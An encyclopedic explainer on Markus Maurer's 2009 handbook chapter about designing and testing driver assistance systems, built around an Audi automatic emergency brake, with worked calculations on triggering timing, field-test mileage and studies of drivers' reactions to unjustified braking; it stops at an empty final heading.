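# Markus Maurer's handbook chapter on designing and testing driver assistance systems

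## The chapter, its author and its basic concepts

"Entwurf und Test von Fahrerassistenzsystemen" ("Design and testing of driver assistance systems") is a chapter by the German engineer Markus Maurer in a handbook published in 2009. Driver assistance systems help a person drive a car, for instance by keeping the distance to the car ahead. Maurer describes a process for deciding, early in development, what such a system should do, using an automatic emergency brake as his example. This system brakes by itself when it calculates that a frontal collision is imminent. He also describes how to test it. The manufacturer is responsible for the system's automatic braking, including when it misinterprets traffic.

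### The handbook and the author

The first edition of the *Handbuch Fahrerassistenzsysteme*, which Winner, Hakuli and Wolf edited in 2009, has 44 chapters by 95 experts from industry and universities. Hermann Winner had led the series development of adaptive cruise control at the supplier Bosch, and he based the book's outline on lectures he had given at the Technical University of Darmstadt since 2002. He explains in the preface that German readers could not find a comprehensive account of the field because the existing books concentrated on single aspects such as control.

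Maurer's chapter is the fifth in the handbook (pages 43 to 54) and belongs to the opening part on the foundations of development. The four chapters before it deal with human driving performance, models of driver behaviour, traffic safety and the interface between driver and system. The three after it deal with evaluation. Maurer begins by clarifying the term "driver assistance systems", gives his motivation and considers the systems from the driver's side. He turns to systematic design on page 45 and applies it to the emergency brake from page 47. There he defines the function around its user, discusses the system architecture (the arrangement of the parts and their connections) and ends with testing. One test concerns justified triggering, which means braking when a collision really threatens. For unjustified triggering, which means braking when no collision threatens, he seeks a probability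 of error, and the heading adds the keyword "Trojan horses". Although the title names testing alongside design, testing gets two pages at most, since it starts on page 51 and the summary starts on page 52.

Maurer came to driver assistance from automated driving. He wrote his doctoral thesis in the 1990s at the University of the Armed Forces in Munich, where researchers equipped vehicles with cameras and computers to steer and control their speed on their own. He tested his ideas in two of these vehicles, VaMP and VaMoRs, which became known internationally for automatic drives on European motorways. In 1995 an automated vehicle travelled from Munich to Odense in Denmark at up to 175 km/h, with about 95 per cent of the trip automated, according to *Three Decades of Driver Assistance Systems* (Bengler, Dietmayer and colleagues, 2014), a review that Maurer co-wrote. He worked on driver assistance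 at Audi from 2000 to 2007 and has held the chair of vehicle electronics at the Technical University of Braunschweig since 2008.

The chapter's example comes from Audi, where the design process grew out of a research project on automatic emergency braking. Maurer and his co-author K.-F. Wörsdörfer presented the process at a seminar in 2002. Maurer describes this history in his English chapter for *Automotive Systems Engineering* (2013), which he edited with Winner. That chapter covers much of the same ground as the handbook chapter and explains several of its basic concepts more fully.

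### What counts as driver assistance

In 2013 Maurer reserved the term "driver assistance system" for systems that use machine perception to recognise their environment and the current situation, so that they can support the driver appropriately in the driving task. In machine perception, software works out what is there from the data of sensors such as radar or cameras. He credited the definition to the second edition of the handbook chapter, from 2012. The chapter fills the same pages in the first edition, so the definition very probably goes back to 2009.

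Adaptive cruise control clearly meets the definition. It holds a chosen speed until its sensor detects a slower vehicle ahead, then slows the car to keep a safe distance. In the 2010 Audi A8, one of Maurer's examples, two 77-gigahertz radar sensors detect the vehicles in front. Ordinary cruise control falls outside the definition because it measures only the car's own speed. A parking aid that detects obstacles by ultrasound and beeps qualifies, even though it does not operate the car's controls. A rear-view camera alone does not qualify, because it leaves all recognition to the driver.

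Anti-lock braking is harder to classify. It monitors wheel speed and briefly lowers the brake pressure when a wheel is about to lock, so that the car stays steerable. Bengler and colleagues count it among the first active driver assistance systems. In their history, it was in series production from 1978 and belongs to an early generation that relied on sensors of the vehicle's own state. Maurer co-wrote that history, so he does not always use "driver assistance" in his narrow sense.

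Anti-lock braking falls outside Maurer's narrow definition because it works without recognising the traffic situation. A locking wheel is a sign of a slippery road, and the road is part of the environment, but the system regulates wheel slip in the same way whether the road ahead is empty or a lorry is standing ten metres away. Electronic stability control also falls outside the definition. It adds a sensor for the car's rotation and brakes individual wheels to keep the car on the path the driver is steering.

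The definition also excludes driverless vehicles, which perceive traffic by machine but have no driver to support. This distinction matters for safety because developers of assistance systems have largely relied on the human as the fallback in critical and unforeseen situations, as Graubohm and Maurer (2024) note in *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf*.

In a 2013 discussion of how car makers should divide up their departments, Maurer gives a reason for defining assistance systems by machine perception. The interface between an assistance function and the actuator it commands, such as the brake, is straightforward to describe, but the interface between perception and the function is much more complex and less well understood. He expected engineers to keep modifying it for decades. The definition therefore groups together systems that share the hardest part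 of the work.

It also covers systems that can fail while every component is intact. Maurer's example is a radar that can go "blind" when raindrops of a certain size, or dirt on the antenna cover, keep it from recognising relevant objects. Adaptive cruise control has to detect this and switch itself off until the radar's view improves. The failure would be more dangerous if a radar correctly registered an echo from a metal plate in the road but the software mistook the plate for a stationary car. The emergency brake would then stop the car on an open road, even though all the parts worked as their makers specified.

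Better sensors would reduce such errors but not eliminate them, because emergency braking depends on predicting what will happen next. No sensor can measure whether the driver is about to swerve or whether the car in front will pull away in the next second.

### The driver's side

For Maurer, design always starts with the driver's needs. He adds in 2013 that a system's commercial success can depend on the needs drivers feel rather than on its objective effect. The history of electronic stability control supports this, although the technology falls outside his definition. Bengler and colleagues cite studies that rank such systems second only to the seat belt in protecting occupants. The technology reached the market in 1995, but car makers fitted it much more widely only after the "moose test" of the Mercedes A-Class, a swerving manoeuvre that drew press attention, made the public aware of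 the benefit.

This starting point went against the industry's usual practice. German car makers had organised their development departments by component, and early assistance systems were developed within those departments. Engineers responsible for the brakes, for example, saw that the brakes could do something new if a radar triggered them. Teams for different actuators then built separate systems around the parts they knew, until several sets of sensors covered much the same stretch of road. Customers do not experience these divisions. Braking distance, Maurer's example of a property they care about, depends on the wheel brakes, the axles, the tyres and several control systems together.

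Maurer also wants developers to establish whether untrained users can control the system's functional gaps and failures in every situation, and whether the function and its limits can be made transparent to those users. One technical obstacle to transparency, in his view, is that car makers distributed diagnosis over many control units. Each unit keeps its own list of reasons for switching a function off, and as these lists grow, the driver can no longer tell why the function is unavailable. Maurer's remedy, which goes back to his doctoral work, is that the car should hold one central representation of what it can currently perceive and do, and use it to explain its behaviour to the driver.

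Drivers do not necessarily value what prevents injuries. Most owners of cars with automatic emergency braking, for example, will never experience the collision it is meant for, but they would immediately notice a single unjustified braking. A process that starts from the driver has to consider both what drivers value and what prevents injuries.

### Design, test, validation and release

Engineers use the word "design" in more than one sense, even within one book. In the opening chapter of Maurer and Winner, Winner uses "system design" to cover everything from the concept through implementation to verification and validation. The German *Entwurf* in Maurer's title has a narrower meaning. Graubohm and Maurer define it as turning an abstract aim, usually a benefit to customers, into concrete technical solutions. These solutions should be based on a comprehensive set of requirements and already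 validated by initial studies or prototypes. Developers work out the series product, plan its manufacture and secure its release only after this stage.

In a test, someone runs the system, or a model of it, under known conditions and compares what happens with what ought to happen. Verification uses tests and other checks to establish that the system meets its written requirements. Validation concerns whether the system is fit for its purpose in the hands of the people who will use it. An emergency brake could pass every test against its specification and still fail validation if the braking startled drivers into doing something dangerous. Developers validate a concept during design and have to validate again once the product is finished. In 2013, Winner saw no lack of procedures, but he observed that companies very often took a pragmatic approach to deciding how to validate a system's objectives,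 which saved time and money but left "a latent, mostly unknown risk".

Release is the decision that a system may be produced and sold. According to Graubohm and Maurer, decision-makers in the manufacturing company always take this decision, and in the European Union outside testing organisations may also have to approve the product before it reaches the market. Test results alone cannot settle the decision, because somebody has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum et al., 2024), which Maurer co-wrote, describes an informal yardstick for making this judgement about assistance systems. Human driving ability serves as the measure of acceptable risk as long as the driver can overrule the system, or the system engages only where a human driver could no longer control the situation. An emergency brake meets the second condition when it triggers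 correctly. If it triggers on an open road, the yardstick applies only if the driver can overrule the braking in time.

### The V-model and functional safety

The V-model arranges development in a V shape. Going down the left arm, engineers break the users' requirements into a logical architecture, a technical architecture and finally specifications for individual software components, and then write those components. Going up the right arm, they join the parts together and test them level by level, ending with an acceptance test of the whole system. Each requirement on the left has test cases on the right. Maurer credits the model with bringing much more structure into the work of car makers and their suppliers, but notes that as the requirements become more detailed, it becomes more obvious how little of a complex assistance system the tests cover. In 2013 he places the model's origin in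 the development of defence systems, while Graubohm and Maurer trace it to software projects at NASA. Both texts report the objection that working strictly from the top down requires complete requirements at the outset. Developers of a new function do not have them, and in practice they go through the steps several times. Maurer's own process allows for this with a short inner loop, in which experts revise the intended function before anyone builds a prototype.

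Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. A malfunction may come from a random hardware fault or from a systematic fault, which people introduce through mistakes in development or production. The standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, appeared only in 2011, after the first edition of the handbook. Until then developers had IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which it derives. Under ISO 26262, developers combine each hazard with the driving situations in which it could arise. They then grade the severity of the possible harm, the exposure to the situation and the ability of the driver or others to control the event. These grades determine an integrity level, which sets how often hardware may fail and how much care development requires. As Winner pointed out in 2013, the standard covers failures of the system but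 not the functional limits that all machine perception has. It therefore does not cover the case of the metal plate mistaken for a car. Salem and colleagues explain that hazards of this kind, which arise from insufficient specification or performance, became the subject of a separate and later standard, ISO 21448. When Maurer wrote the chapter in 2009, no automotive standard covered the failures most characteristic of the systems he had defined.

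## The design process and the emergency brake example

Maurer and Wörsdörfer presented the design process in a talk on 20 November 2002 at the Haus der Technik, a training institute for engineers in Essen. The talk's title translates as "Reducing accident severity through driver assistance systems with machine perception: potential and risks". Graubohm and Maurer class the Audi project behind the talk as advance development, the stage in which a manufacturer explores an idea before committing to use it in a series product.

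Maurer used the same simple diagram of the process for more than a decade. Horst Glaser, Audi's long-time head of chassis development, presented a more technical notation in 2006, but it did not catch on.

### A circle with a shortcut

In the version Maurer published in 2013 in Maurer and Winner, the design process is a circle. It starts with a benefit to the customer, from which developers derive a first definition of the function. Experts then question this definition. Less than halfway round, a shortcut leads back to the start, so the diagram has a short inner loop and a long outer one.

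In the inner loop, the experts ask whether the company can build the function with current technology. They consider again whether untrained users could control and understand it, and ask whether there is a sensible interface between driver and system. They also consider whether customers could afford the system and whether it suits the brand. If any answer is no, the developers change the function and start again.

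The experts come from different departments, and outsiders join them if necessary. Much of their work is discussion, but well-equipped laboratories also use simulation, from pure software models to the vehicle-in-the-loop, in which a driver in a real car reacts to simulated traffic. Maurer allows for an occasional experimental set-up to settle a basic question, but nobody builds a prototype of the system until the experts agree on a definition that resolves every conflict they have found.

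After that agreement, the developers continue the outer loop by working out the system architecture, a safety concept and the "package", the space that the parts need in the car. They build a prototype and validate it in tests and simulation. A full pass through the loop produces a functional definition with specifications, and the developers may repeat the loop depending on the test results.

*Systematic Design of Automated Driving Functions Considering Functional Safety Aspects* (Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues, 2017) reports that in an earlier version of the model, technical feasibility was the first check and the safety concept came late in the outer loop. The experts therefore asked early whether drivers could cope with a failure, but the developers specified the protective mechanisms only after much of the design was in place. Later versions moved this work to an earlier stage.

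Maurer wanted academic researchers to start from the user as well. He accepted that some research should proceed without a particular user need in mind, provided the researchers say so and do not suggest a specific benefit to customers.

### What the shortcut saves

An idea that fails in the inner loop has used only some experts' time and a few documents. Graubohm and Maurer estimate that building prototypes and testing them extensively takes many times as much time, money and other resources, so only promising concepts should get that far. Errors found even later are more expensive. Winner pointed out in 2013 that a design error found just before release can delay the start of production, while one found afterwards can force a manufacturer to recall many cars.

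If a prototype costs, to take a hypothetical ratio, twenty times as much as a round of expert discussion, the discussion pays for itself by stopping one unworkable concept in twenty, which experts can do without being especially perceptive.

The experts can also reject an idea that would have worked. No prototype then exists to prove them wrong, and the loss never appears in any budget. Maurer says the value of the inner loop depends on whether the experts can distinguish feasible functions from merely desirable ones. Winner warns that early in the design of a new product, teams can run into problems they didn't foresee or get stuck in endless decision-making.

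The evidence for the savings is practical experience. Maurer calls the approach "extremely powerful" but does not compare it with projects that did not use the inner loop. Graubohm and Maurer describe their later version of the model as descriptive, meaning that it records how developers work in practice. They concede that an ideal process would probably have no iterations, but they consider that unrealistic.

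### Defining the brake around its user

The 2009 chapter gives more space to the "user-oriented function definition" of the emergency brake than to any other step, covering it on pages 47 to 50 of the handbook by Winner and colleagues. *Forward Collision Warning and Avoidance* (Maurer, 2012) gives a practical example with a complete loop. *Development Process of Forward Collision Prevention Systems* (Rieken, Reschka and Maurer, 2016) also uses the Audi project to explain the process. The main design conflict follows from the experts' questions and the triggering rule in Maurer (2013).

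Suppose the developers first propose a brake that prevents every collision with a vehicle ahead. The benefit is obvious, and the technology seems available, since a radar can detect the vehicle and the brakes can act without the driver. The difficulty is whether drivers could control the system's errors. At high speed, a car has to start braking early to stop in time, when an attentive driver may still intend to steer round the obstacle. For example, drivers often close in on a lorry before pulling out to overtake, and a brake that intervened then would disrupt a manoeuvre they had under control.

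One solution is to leave the decision to the driver for as long as possible. According to the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *ADAS Automatic Emergency Brake System*, the usual sequence is a visual or acoustic warning, then brief light braking to get the driver's attention, then full braking. If a hazard appears suddenly, the system can go straight to full braking. A false alarm is more serious at each stage. A needless warning annoys the driver, but needless full braking may cause a rear-end collision.

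Bosch put more weight on the first stage. *Development Strategy for Collision Warning Systems in the Low Price Segment* observes that stronger automatic intervention is more effective but also more dangerous in a malfunction, which makes such systems much more expensive to develop and safeguard. Bosch therefore combined a very early warning with functions that help drivers respond, and expected this to be comparably effective without strong intervention. The approach depends on the driver reacting, and a warning does little for someone who has fallen asleep or freezes.

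The Audi project kept automatic braking but delayed it. Maurer cites a doctoral thesis by S. Kopischke (Technical University of Braunschweig, 2000) for the rule that the brake should trigger only once the driver can no longer avoid an accident "within the limits of handling", meaning by any braking or steering the car is physically capable of. This changes the function from preventing collisions to reducing their severity, as in the title of the 2002 talk. It also makes the brake awkward to test, because whenever the brake triggers correctly, a crash follows.

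### The last moment to brake and the last moment to steer

A short calculation shows what the rule implies, using figures from elementary mechanics and not from Maurer or Audi. A car approaches an obstacle at a closing speed *v* and has to move 2 metres sideways to get past it. The car can brake or accelerate sideways at 8 metres per second squared, roughly what good tyres achieve on a dry road. The obstacle stands still or moves at constant speed, and the brakes and steering respond instantly.

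To avoid a collision by braking alone, the driver must start at least *v*/(2 × 8) seconds before the car would hit the obstacle at its present speed. This time grows in proportion to the closing speed, *v*. Steering takes √(2 × 2/8), or about 0.71 seconds, at any speed, because the car always has to move the same distance sideways. The collision becomes unavoidable once both of these moments have passed.

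| Closing speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer | Impact speed if full braking starts at the later moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 0.63 s (6 m away) | 0.71 s (7 m away) | about 0 km/h |
| 54 km/h | 0.94 s (14 m away) | 0.71 s (11 m away) | 27 km/h |
| 72 km/h | 1.25 s (25 m away) | 0.71 s (14 m away) | 47 km/h |
| 108 km/h | 1.88 s (56 m away) | 0.71 s (21 m away) | 85 km/h |

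Below about 41 km/h, the driver's last chance to steer clear comes before the last chance to stop, and a brake that waits for the last moment still removes almost all of the speed. Above that, the driver can still steer clear after it is too late to stop. At 72 km/h this leaves a gap of about half a second, or 11 metres, in which braking would prevent the crash but the rule forbids it. Braking after the gap still cuts the impact speed to 47 km/h, which reduces the kinetic energy by 57 per cent. However, real brakes need time to build up pressure, and a delay of 0.2 seconds raises the impact speed to about 56 km/h.

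The rule limits harm because the brake never prevents a manoeuvre that could have saved the driver. It also reduces how far ahead the system has to predict what other people will do. To give a driver one second to react and then enough room to stop from 72 km/h, a warning has to come 2.25 seconds before impact. The driver could still avoid the collision by swerving 1.5 seconds after the warning, so many such warnings will be unnecessary.

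A late trigger also reduces the damage when the system detects an obstacle that does not exist, as with the metal plate. Braking from 25 metres away would stop a car travelling at 72 km/h on an open road. If the brake waits until the car is 14 metres away and releases once it has passed the plate, the car loses only about 25 km/h. That could still cause a rear-end collision, but the driver behind has a much better chance of avoiding one. The rule does not prevent unnecessary braking, since a phantom obstacle meets the triggering condition as easily as a real one.

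How much benefit the rule sacrifices depends on whose driving ability defines "unavoidable". Developers have to make this judgement about drivers themselves, because they cannot derive it from mechanics. Few drivers ever swerve at the limit of their tyres. If developers assume a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, steering takes a full second and the brake can trigger 20 metres away. The impact speed then falls from 47 to 32 km/h, but the system will occasionally brake when a skilled driver could have avoided the collision.

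The car could also steer itself around the obstacle. According to *Steering and evasion assist* (2012), evasive steering has high potential for avoiding collisions in many situations, but automating it is demanding. The system must also confirm that the space beside the obstacle is free, whereas braking keeps the car in its lane.

### Architecture, sensors and redundancy

Writing in 2013, Maurer distinguishes a system's functional architecture, which describes what its parts do and what information they exchange, from its hardware architecture of control units and cables. The functional architecture from his 1990s doctoral thesis had needed only extensions by then, although new data networks had revolutionised the hardware. For the emergency brake, it makes sense to settle how perception, the triggering decision and braking work together before choosing a radar.

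In practice, Audi could not choose sensors based strictly on what the function required. For the forward view of the 2010 A8, its engineers examined several kinds of radar, laser-based lidar, stereo cameras and a depth-measuring camera called a photonic mixing device. They had samples of almost every type from several suppliers. Because the industry lacked established measures and reference sensors, they relied on internal criteria and expert knowledge to choose. Maurer wanted future developers to calculate what an assistance function requires of its sensors and then measure whether a sensor meets those requirements.

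The triggering rule shows what such a requirement could look like. Besides distance and closing speed, the system needs to know how far the obstacle extends across the car's path, because this affects the last moment at which the driver can steer around it. At 72 km/h, the driver must start steering at least 14 metres before the obstacle if the car has to move 2 metres sideways, but only 10 metres before it if the car has to move 1 metre. A sensor that measures distance precisely but locates a vehicle's edges imprecisely would make the brake trigger too early or too late.

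Besides its two radars, the finished A8 had a video camera that also recognised vehicles ahead. If either kind of sensor can trigger the brake, the system misses fewer real obstacles but reacts to the false detections of both. Requiring both to agree reduces these false reactions, but the system then misses more real obstacles. Suppose each kind recognises 95 per cent of real obstacles and reports a nonexistent one in one situation in a thousand. If their errors are independent, requiring agreement cuts false detections to one situation in a million and lowers recognition only to about 90 per cent.

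For an emergency brake this is usually a good trade-off, because a driver whose system fails to trigger is no worse off than one without the system, as long as they don't rely on it. But the assumption of independence is doubtful, because heavy rain can impair a radar and a camera at the same time, and an object that produces a strong radar echo may also look like a car to the camera.

Winner noted in 2013 that systems in which two out of three sensors must agree are good at diagnosing their own faults but very expensive and less reliable overall. He saw promise in analytical redundancy, in which software checks a signal against values calculated from other measurements. This can improve signal quality without a third set of hardware.

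### What discussion can reveal

Experts can find the conflict between braking early and leaving the driver free to steer without building anything, because it follows from two formulas and a little knowledge of how people overtake. In another example, from Graubohm and Maurer, a function requires a sensor range that no known technology offers, so there is no point in building it and the developers have to revise the requirements. Experts can also see early that a system will be too expensive or that its parts will not fit behind the bumper.

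Experts are less reliable when they predict how people will behave. One question in the inner loop is whether untrained users can control a sudden braking, but the experts who answer it are trained and know that the braking is coming. In *Aktive Gefahrenbremsungen*, Fuchs, Abendroth and Bruder investigated drivers' reactions by exposing 90 people in real cars and lorries on a test track to different designs of automatic hazard braking. They recorded brake pressure, distance and time to collision, along with the drivers' actions, eye movements and physiological responses. Experts can identify the designs worth comparing in such an experiment, but those designs still have to be tested with drivers.

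Developers may also have to revise an agreement once they have real components. In 2013 Maurer warned that prototypes of new sensors may become available only shortly before a system goes on sale. The developers learn only then whether production sensors meet the specifications from the start of the project. If the sensors do not, the developers may have to repeat the design loop and change the function just before production begins, for instance by stopping the brake from reacting to stationary objects.

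This weakens the cost argument for the systems that Maurer's definition covers. The inner loop is cheap because it relies on assumptions instead of hardware, but for machine perception the most important assumption may remain untested until changes are most expensive. Maurer's process allows for the extra loop but doesn't make it cheaper. Even a prototype with production sensors may not test that assumption fully, because a few cars driven for some months may never encounter the metal plate that would make them brake.

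## Testing the emergency brake and deciding on release

In the 2009 handbook by Winner and colleagues, Maurer treats the testing of justified and unjustified triggering separately because developers know what an imminent collision looks like and can stage one as often as they like, but cannot stage most unjustified braking. If they knew which situations caused it, they would already have corrected the system.

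As with the choice of sensors, a brake that misses fewer real obstacles tends to react to more obstacles that do not exist. Mercedes acknowledged to the Luxembourg magazine Autotouring that it could not always prevent false warnings or braking, particularly in more responsive systems. Both tests are needed, since a brake that triggered at every parked car would pass any test of whether it triggers when it should.

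### The vehicle-in-the-loop test

Maurer explains in Maurer and Winner that a collision followed every time the Audi brake triggered correctly, so developers could justify testing it with real cars only in exceptional cases, such as a crash test. Conventional driving simulators were also unsuitable, because they cannot reproduce the deceleration of emergency braking together with a natural view of the road, and they can make drivers motion sick. Drivers had to feel the braking properly because the developers wanted to know how people react to it.

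The vehicle-in-the-loop method keeps the driver, the car and the track real and simulates only the other traffic. The handbook has a separate chapter on the method, which covers the traffic simulation, the positioning of the car within it, the driver's augmented view and the sensor models. A test with a lorry ahead could run as follows:

1. The driver accelerates to 72 km/h on an empty test area. Instruments measure the car's position and direction, and a computer places the car at the matching point on a simulated road.
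2. The computer moves a simulated lorry along the road ahead of the car.
3. The driver wears transparent glasses that add the lorry to the real view of the track.
4. A sensor model calculates what the radar would report about the lorry. The braking function receives this instead of real radar data.
5. The lorry stops abruptly. The function calculates that a collision is unavoidable and applies the car's real brakes. The driver feels the full deceleration, and the computer updates the simulation with the car's new speed.

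The car then collides only with an image, and the developers can repeat the same crash with the next driver. According to Maurer, drivers do not get motion sickness with the transparent glasses. But the method needs accurate timing. At 72 km/h a car covers a metre in 50 milliseconds, so if the picture lags by that much, a stationary lorry appears a metre too far away.

In this test, the function triggers the brake using data from a sensor model instead of the real sensors. The model contains only the errors its makers put in. For example, they can make the simulated radar lose the lorry in heavy rain or measure its distance imprecisely. If they do not know that a metal plate can produce a radar signal like a car's, the model will not include that error. A successful test shows that the function triggers at the right moment and that drivers cope with the braking, provided the real sensors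 perform as modelled.

In *Absicherungsstrategien für Fahrerassistenzsysteme mit Umfeldwahrnehmung*, report F 98 of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, Weitzel, Winner and colleagues (2014) raise further difficulties with simulation. Developers have to show that a simulation remains valid across many different conditions. They may also have to give the simulated road users a kind of artificial intelligence to make them react realistically to the car.

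Developers can test the real sensors with a physical target, but it has to resemble a vehicle to those sensors. Weitzel and colleagues describe how researchers measured the radar reflections of several classes of car from different directions to work out how a representative target must reflect radar. Such a target shows how the radar handles a typical car, but the radar might still miss a trailer with an unusual shape.

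### The Trojan horse

The heading of Maurer's section on unjustified triggering combines the terms "error probability" and "Trojan horses". It doesn't define "Trojan horses", but the term most likely refers to silent testing in customers' cars. In a silent test, the manufacturer sells cars with the braking function connected to the sensors but not to the brakes, and each car records every time the function would have braked. This interpretation rests partly on the name, since the function is hidden in a car that people bought for other reasons, as the soldiers were hidden in the wooden horse. It also rests on the amount of driving needed to estimate an error probability.

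Silent testing would suit the Audi brake particularly well because that brake is meant to wait until a crash is unavoidable. If it would have braked and the car drove on undamaged, the triggering was unjustified. With a brake that intervenes earlier, engineers would have to find out whether the driver had just avoided a real collision.

Silent testing also gives the developers real sensor data from ordinary roads, including dirt, rain and objects that nobody thought of simulating. A car with adaptive cruise control already has a forward radar, so the manufacturer may not need to add sensors. But since the system never brakes the car, the developers cannot learn from silent testing whether unjustified braking would startle the driver or whether the car behind would stop in time.

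### How far the cars have to drive

The following illustrative calculation does not come from Maurer. If unjustified triggerings occur at random, at a constant average rate of *r* per kilometre, the probability of observing none in *n* kilometres is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. A manufacturer that has observed none in *n* kilometres can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one per 10 million km, the cars have to drive about 30 million km without an unjustified triggering.

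The table compares a small test fleet with customers' cars. Each customer drives 14,300 km a year, the German average according to figures from Weitzel and colleagues.

| | 20 test cars, 50,000 km a year each | 10,000 customer cars, 14,300 km a year each |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in one year | 1 million km | 143 million km |
| Time to drive 30 million km | 30 years | 11 weeks |
| Time to drive 2.4 billion km | 2,400 years | 17 years |

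These times assume that the software and sensors stay the same throughout. If the developers correct the software after 20 million km, strictly speaking they have to start counting again. The customers' journeys also have to resemble those of future buyers. Engineers can learn little about how the brake will behave in Spanish heat from cars that spend the winter in Bavaria. Finally, the cars have to record every time the brake triggers, and the engineers have to classify each case correctly.

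A good brake can easily fail this test. If its true rate is one unjustified triggering per 20 million km, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30 million km without one. If one occurs, the cars must drive about 47 million km in total to support the same claim.

A few million kilometres of driving can establish little about very rare brake triggerings. Weitzel and colleagues report field data from about 2 million km of driving by more than 1,000 people. The first stage of an emergency brake called Pre-Safe triggered once every 50,000 to 100,000 km, and the second stage never triggered. By the same formula, this shows only that the second stage triggers less than about once per 670,000 km. German cars drive about 615 billion km a year, so if all of them had this brake, up to 920,000 second-stage triggerings a year would be compatible with the data.

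Weitzel and colleagues also estimate how much driving it would take to show that an emergency brake is beneficial. They start with the 306,266 accidents involving injury in Germany in 2011 and assume that a quarter were rear-end collisions, that the system can address three quarters of these, and that it reliably prevents half of those, or nearly 29,000 accidents a year. Counting only driving in which the system could help, they arrive at one valid triggering every 7.5 million km. It would then take about 236 million km to show with 95 per cent confidence that the system at least halves the accident rate.

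For unjustified triggering, they require the benefit to be ten times the possible harm, so they multiply the distance by ten, which gives a rough estimate of 2.4 billion km. If the aim were only to show fewer than one unjustified triggering per 75 million km, a tenth of the rate of valid ones, 225 million km without an error would be enough. The small test fleet would still need 225 years to drive that far.

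### How drivers react to unjustified braking

The number of unjustified brakings a manufacturer can accept depends on their consequences. Even at one per 10 million km, a million cars would produce about 1,400 a year.

Fuchs and colleagues studied this kind of braking at the Technical University of Darmstadt's airfield for six companies, including Audi and Bosch. The participants were 60 car drivers, aged 25 to 40 or 50 to 65, and 30 lorry drivers, most of them professionals. They followed a car towing a trailer on a cable at 60 km/h, at a distance of 20 to 25 metres, and read lines from a set of directions as a distraction. To create a real hazard, the researchers made the trailer brake unexpectedly. A winch in the towing car then kept it out of the way, so nobody crashed.

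In other runs the participants' vehicle braked when there was no danger. The researchers had placed a foam car beside the track as a plausible cause for the braking. They compared full braking to a standstill with full and partial braking that each ended after 1.3 seconds. The intended decelerations in cars were 10 metres per second squared for full braking and 6 for partial braking. In lorries they were 7 and 4.

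When the hazard was real, both full and partial automatic braking reduced speed far more in the two seconds after the brake intervened than drivers did on their own. In cars, full braking was hardly more effective than partial braking. The brake pressure rose so slowly that the two differed only after about 0.8 seconds, and by then most drivers were braking themselves. Lorry brakes responded faster, and full braking had a clear advantage over partial braking.

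When the system braked without a hazard, most car drivers recognised the error and few added to the braking. Full braking to a standstill reduced speed much more than either of the shorter interventions. Lorry drivers pressed the brake pedal more often when the intervention was stronger: three of six did so during partial braking, eight of eleven during short full braking and nine of ten during full braking to a standstill. A fast but partial intervention looks promising for lorries because it was effective in real danger and drivers often tolerated it when it was wrong. The samples were too small to establish this statistically.

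Most drivers rated the unjustified braking as disturbing or very disturbing, whichever kind they had experienced. They also looked around more than during justified braking, apparently searching for the cause, and so could have missed something important ahead.

Most participants wanted a way to override the brake. But of the drivers who were pressing the accelerator just before the braking began, almost all then pressed it further down. Fuchs and colleagues conclude that a system must not treat this alone as a wish to override. This complicates any release decision that relies on the driver being able to overrule the brake, because if pressing the accelerator cancels the braking, a startled driver could switch off a justified intervention.

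The University of the Bundeswehr Munich tested drivers by having them pass the same roadside structure several times without incident, then throwing a cube-shaped object into the car's path. After several trials, developers designed emergency brakes so that drivers have to move their foot from the accelerator to the brake and back to get the car moving again. This prevents a foot still on the accelerator from restarting the car's motion, but it does not help a driver cancel unjustified braking while the car is still moving.

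The Darmstadt results apply only to braking without prior warning, at the strengths and speeds that the researchers tested. The study also measured the reactions of drivers in the braking vehicle, whereas much of the danger comes from the vehicle behind. Weitzel and colleagues calculate that a trial needs at least 29 participants, all of whom must succeed, to show that at least 90 per cent of drivers can control a situation. If exactly 90 per cent can control it, the chance that all 29 succeed is below 5 per cent. Even then, the result would strictly apply only to the situation in the trial.

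### Situations missing from the list

Developers could reduce the distance they have to drive by deliberately testing difficult situations. Weitzel and colleagues object that existing methods give developers no objective way to show that their list of situations is complete. A driving situation can always be described in more detail, for instance with the intensity of the rain, the angle of the sun or the shape of the vehicle ahead. These factors can also influence one another, so developers cannot simply multiply their separate probabilities.

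Mechanical engineers often shorten endurance tests by increasing the load on a part. The report identifies no equivalent for machine perception. Combining the worst value of every factor would produce a situation so rare that testing it would reveal little about the risk on the road. Developers can add unfavourable combinations they know from experience, but this does not help with those they have yet to encounter.

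If developers split driving into too many separate situations, they can make a system look safer than it is. Each situation may become so rare that it receives a low integrity level under ISO 26262, although the total risk has not changed.

Weitzel and colleagues propose ranking situations by relevance. They group the factors by driver, vehicle and environment, and then divide them into subclasses such as brightness, precipitation and type of road. For each subclass, developers start with a common and relatively harmless condition, such as dry weather. They then estimate how often the other conditions occur and how much they worsen the property under test, for example the share of drivers who cannot control unjustified braking. Developers multiply the two estimates to decide whether a condition deserves closer study.

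Suppose heavy rain accounts for 1 per cent of driving, and 20 per cent of drivers cannot control an unjustified braking in those conditions. Heavy rain then contributes 0.2 percentage points to the overall share of uncontrollable cases. If dense fog accounts for 0.02 per cent of driving and half of drivers cannot control the braking, fog contributes 0.01 points. With a threshold of one tenth of the largest contribution, developers would investigate different intensities of rain before subdividing fog. The percentages are invented, but the threshold comes from an example by Weitzel and colleagues.

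The method has a separate class for combinations of factors that occur together unusually often, and a "remainder" for conditions that nobody has identified. This helps developers decide where to focus but does not solve the completeness problem, as its authors acknowledge. If most factors turn out to depend on one another, developers must again assess a huge number of individual situations. The remainder is also a guess, because no calculation from the known situations can show how often an unidentified condition will matter. For example, a metal plate that can trigger the brake belongs in the remainder until someone discovers that it can. Silent testing at least gives developers a chance of finding it.

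The report finds no sign that the existing safety controls in road traffic were failing, and it does not conclude that assistance systems on the market were unsafe. It does note that society may never have explicitly defined how much risk it accepts, and that manufacturers and suppliers each compile their own collections of test situations. It recommends common descriptions of driving situations and a public discussion of what assistance systems must be able to do. Until people agree on this, those who decide on release have to set much of the standard themselves.

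### Current rules for emergency braking

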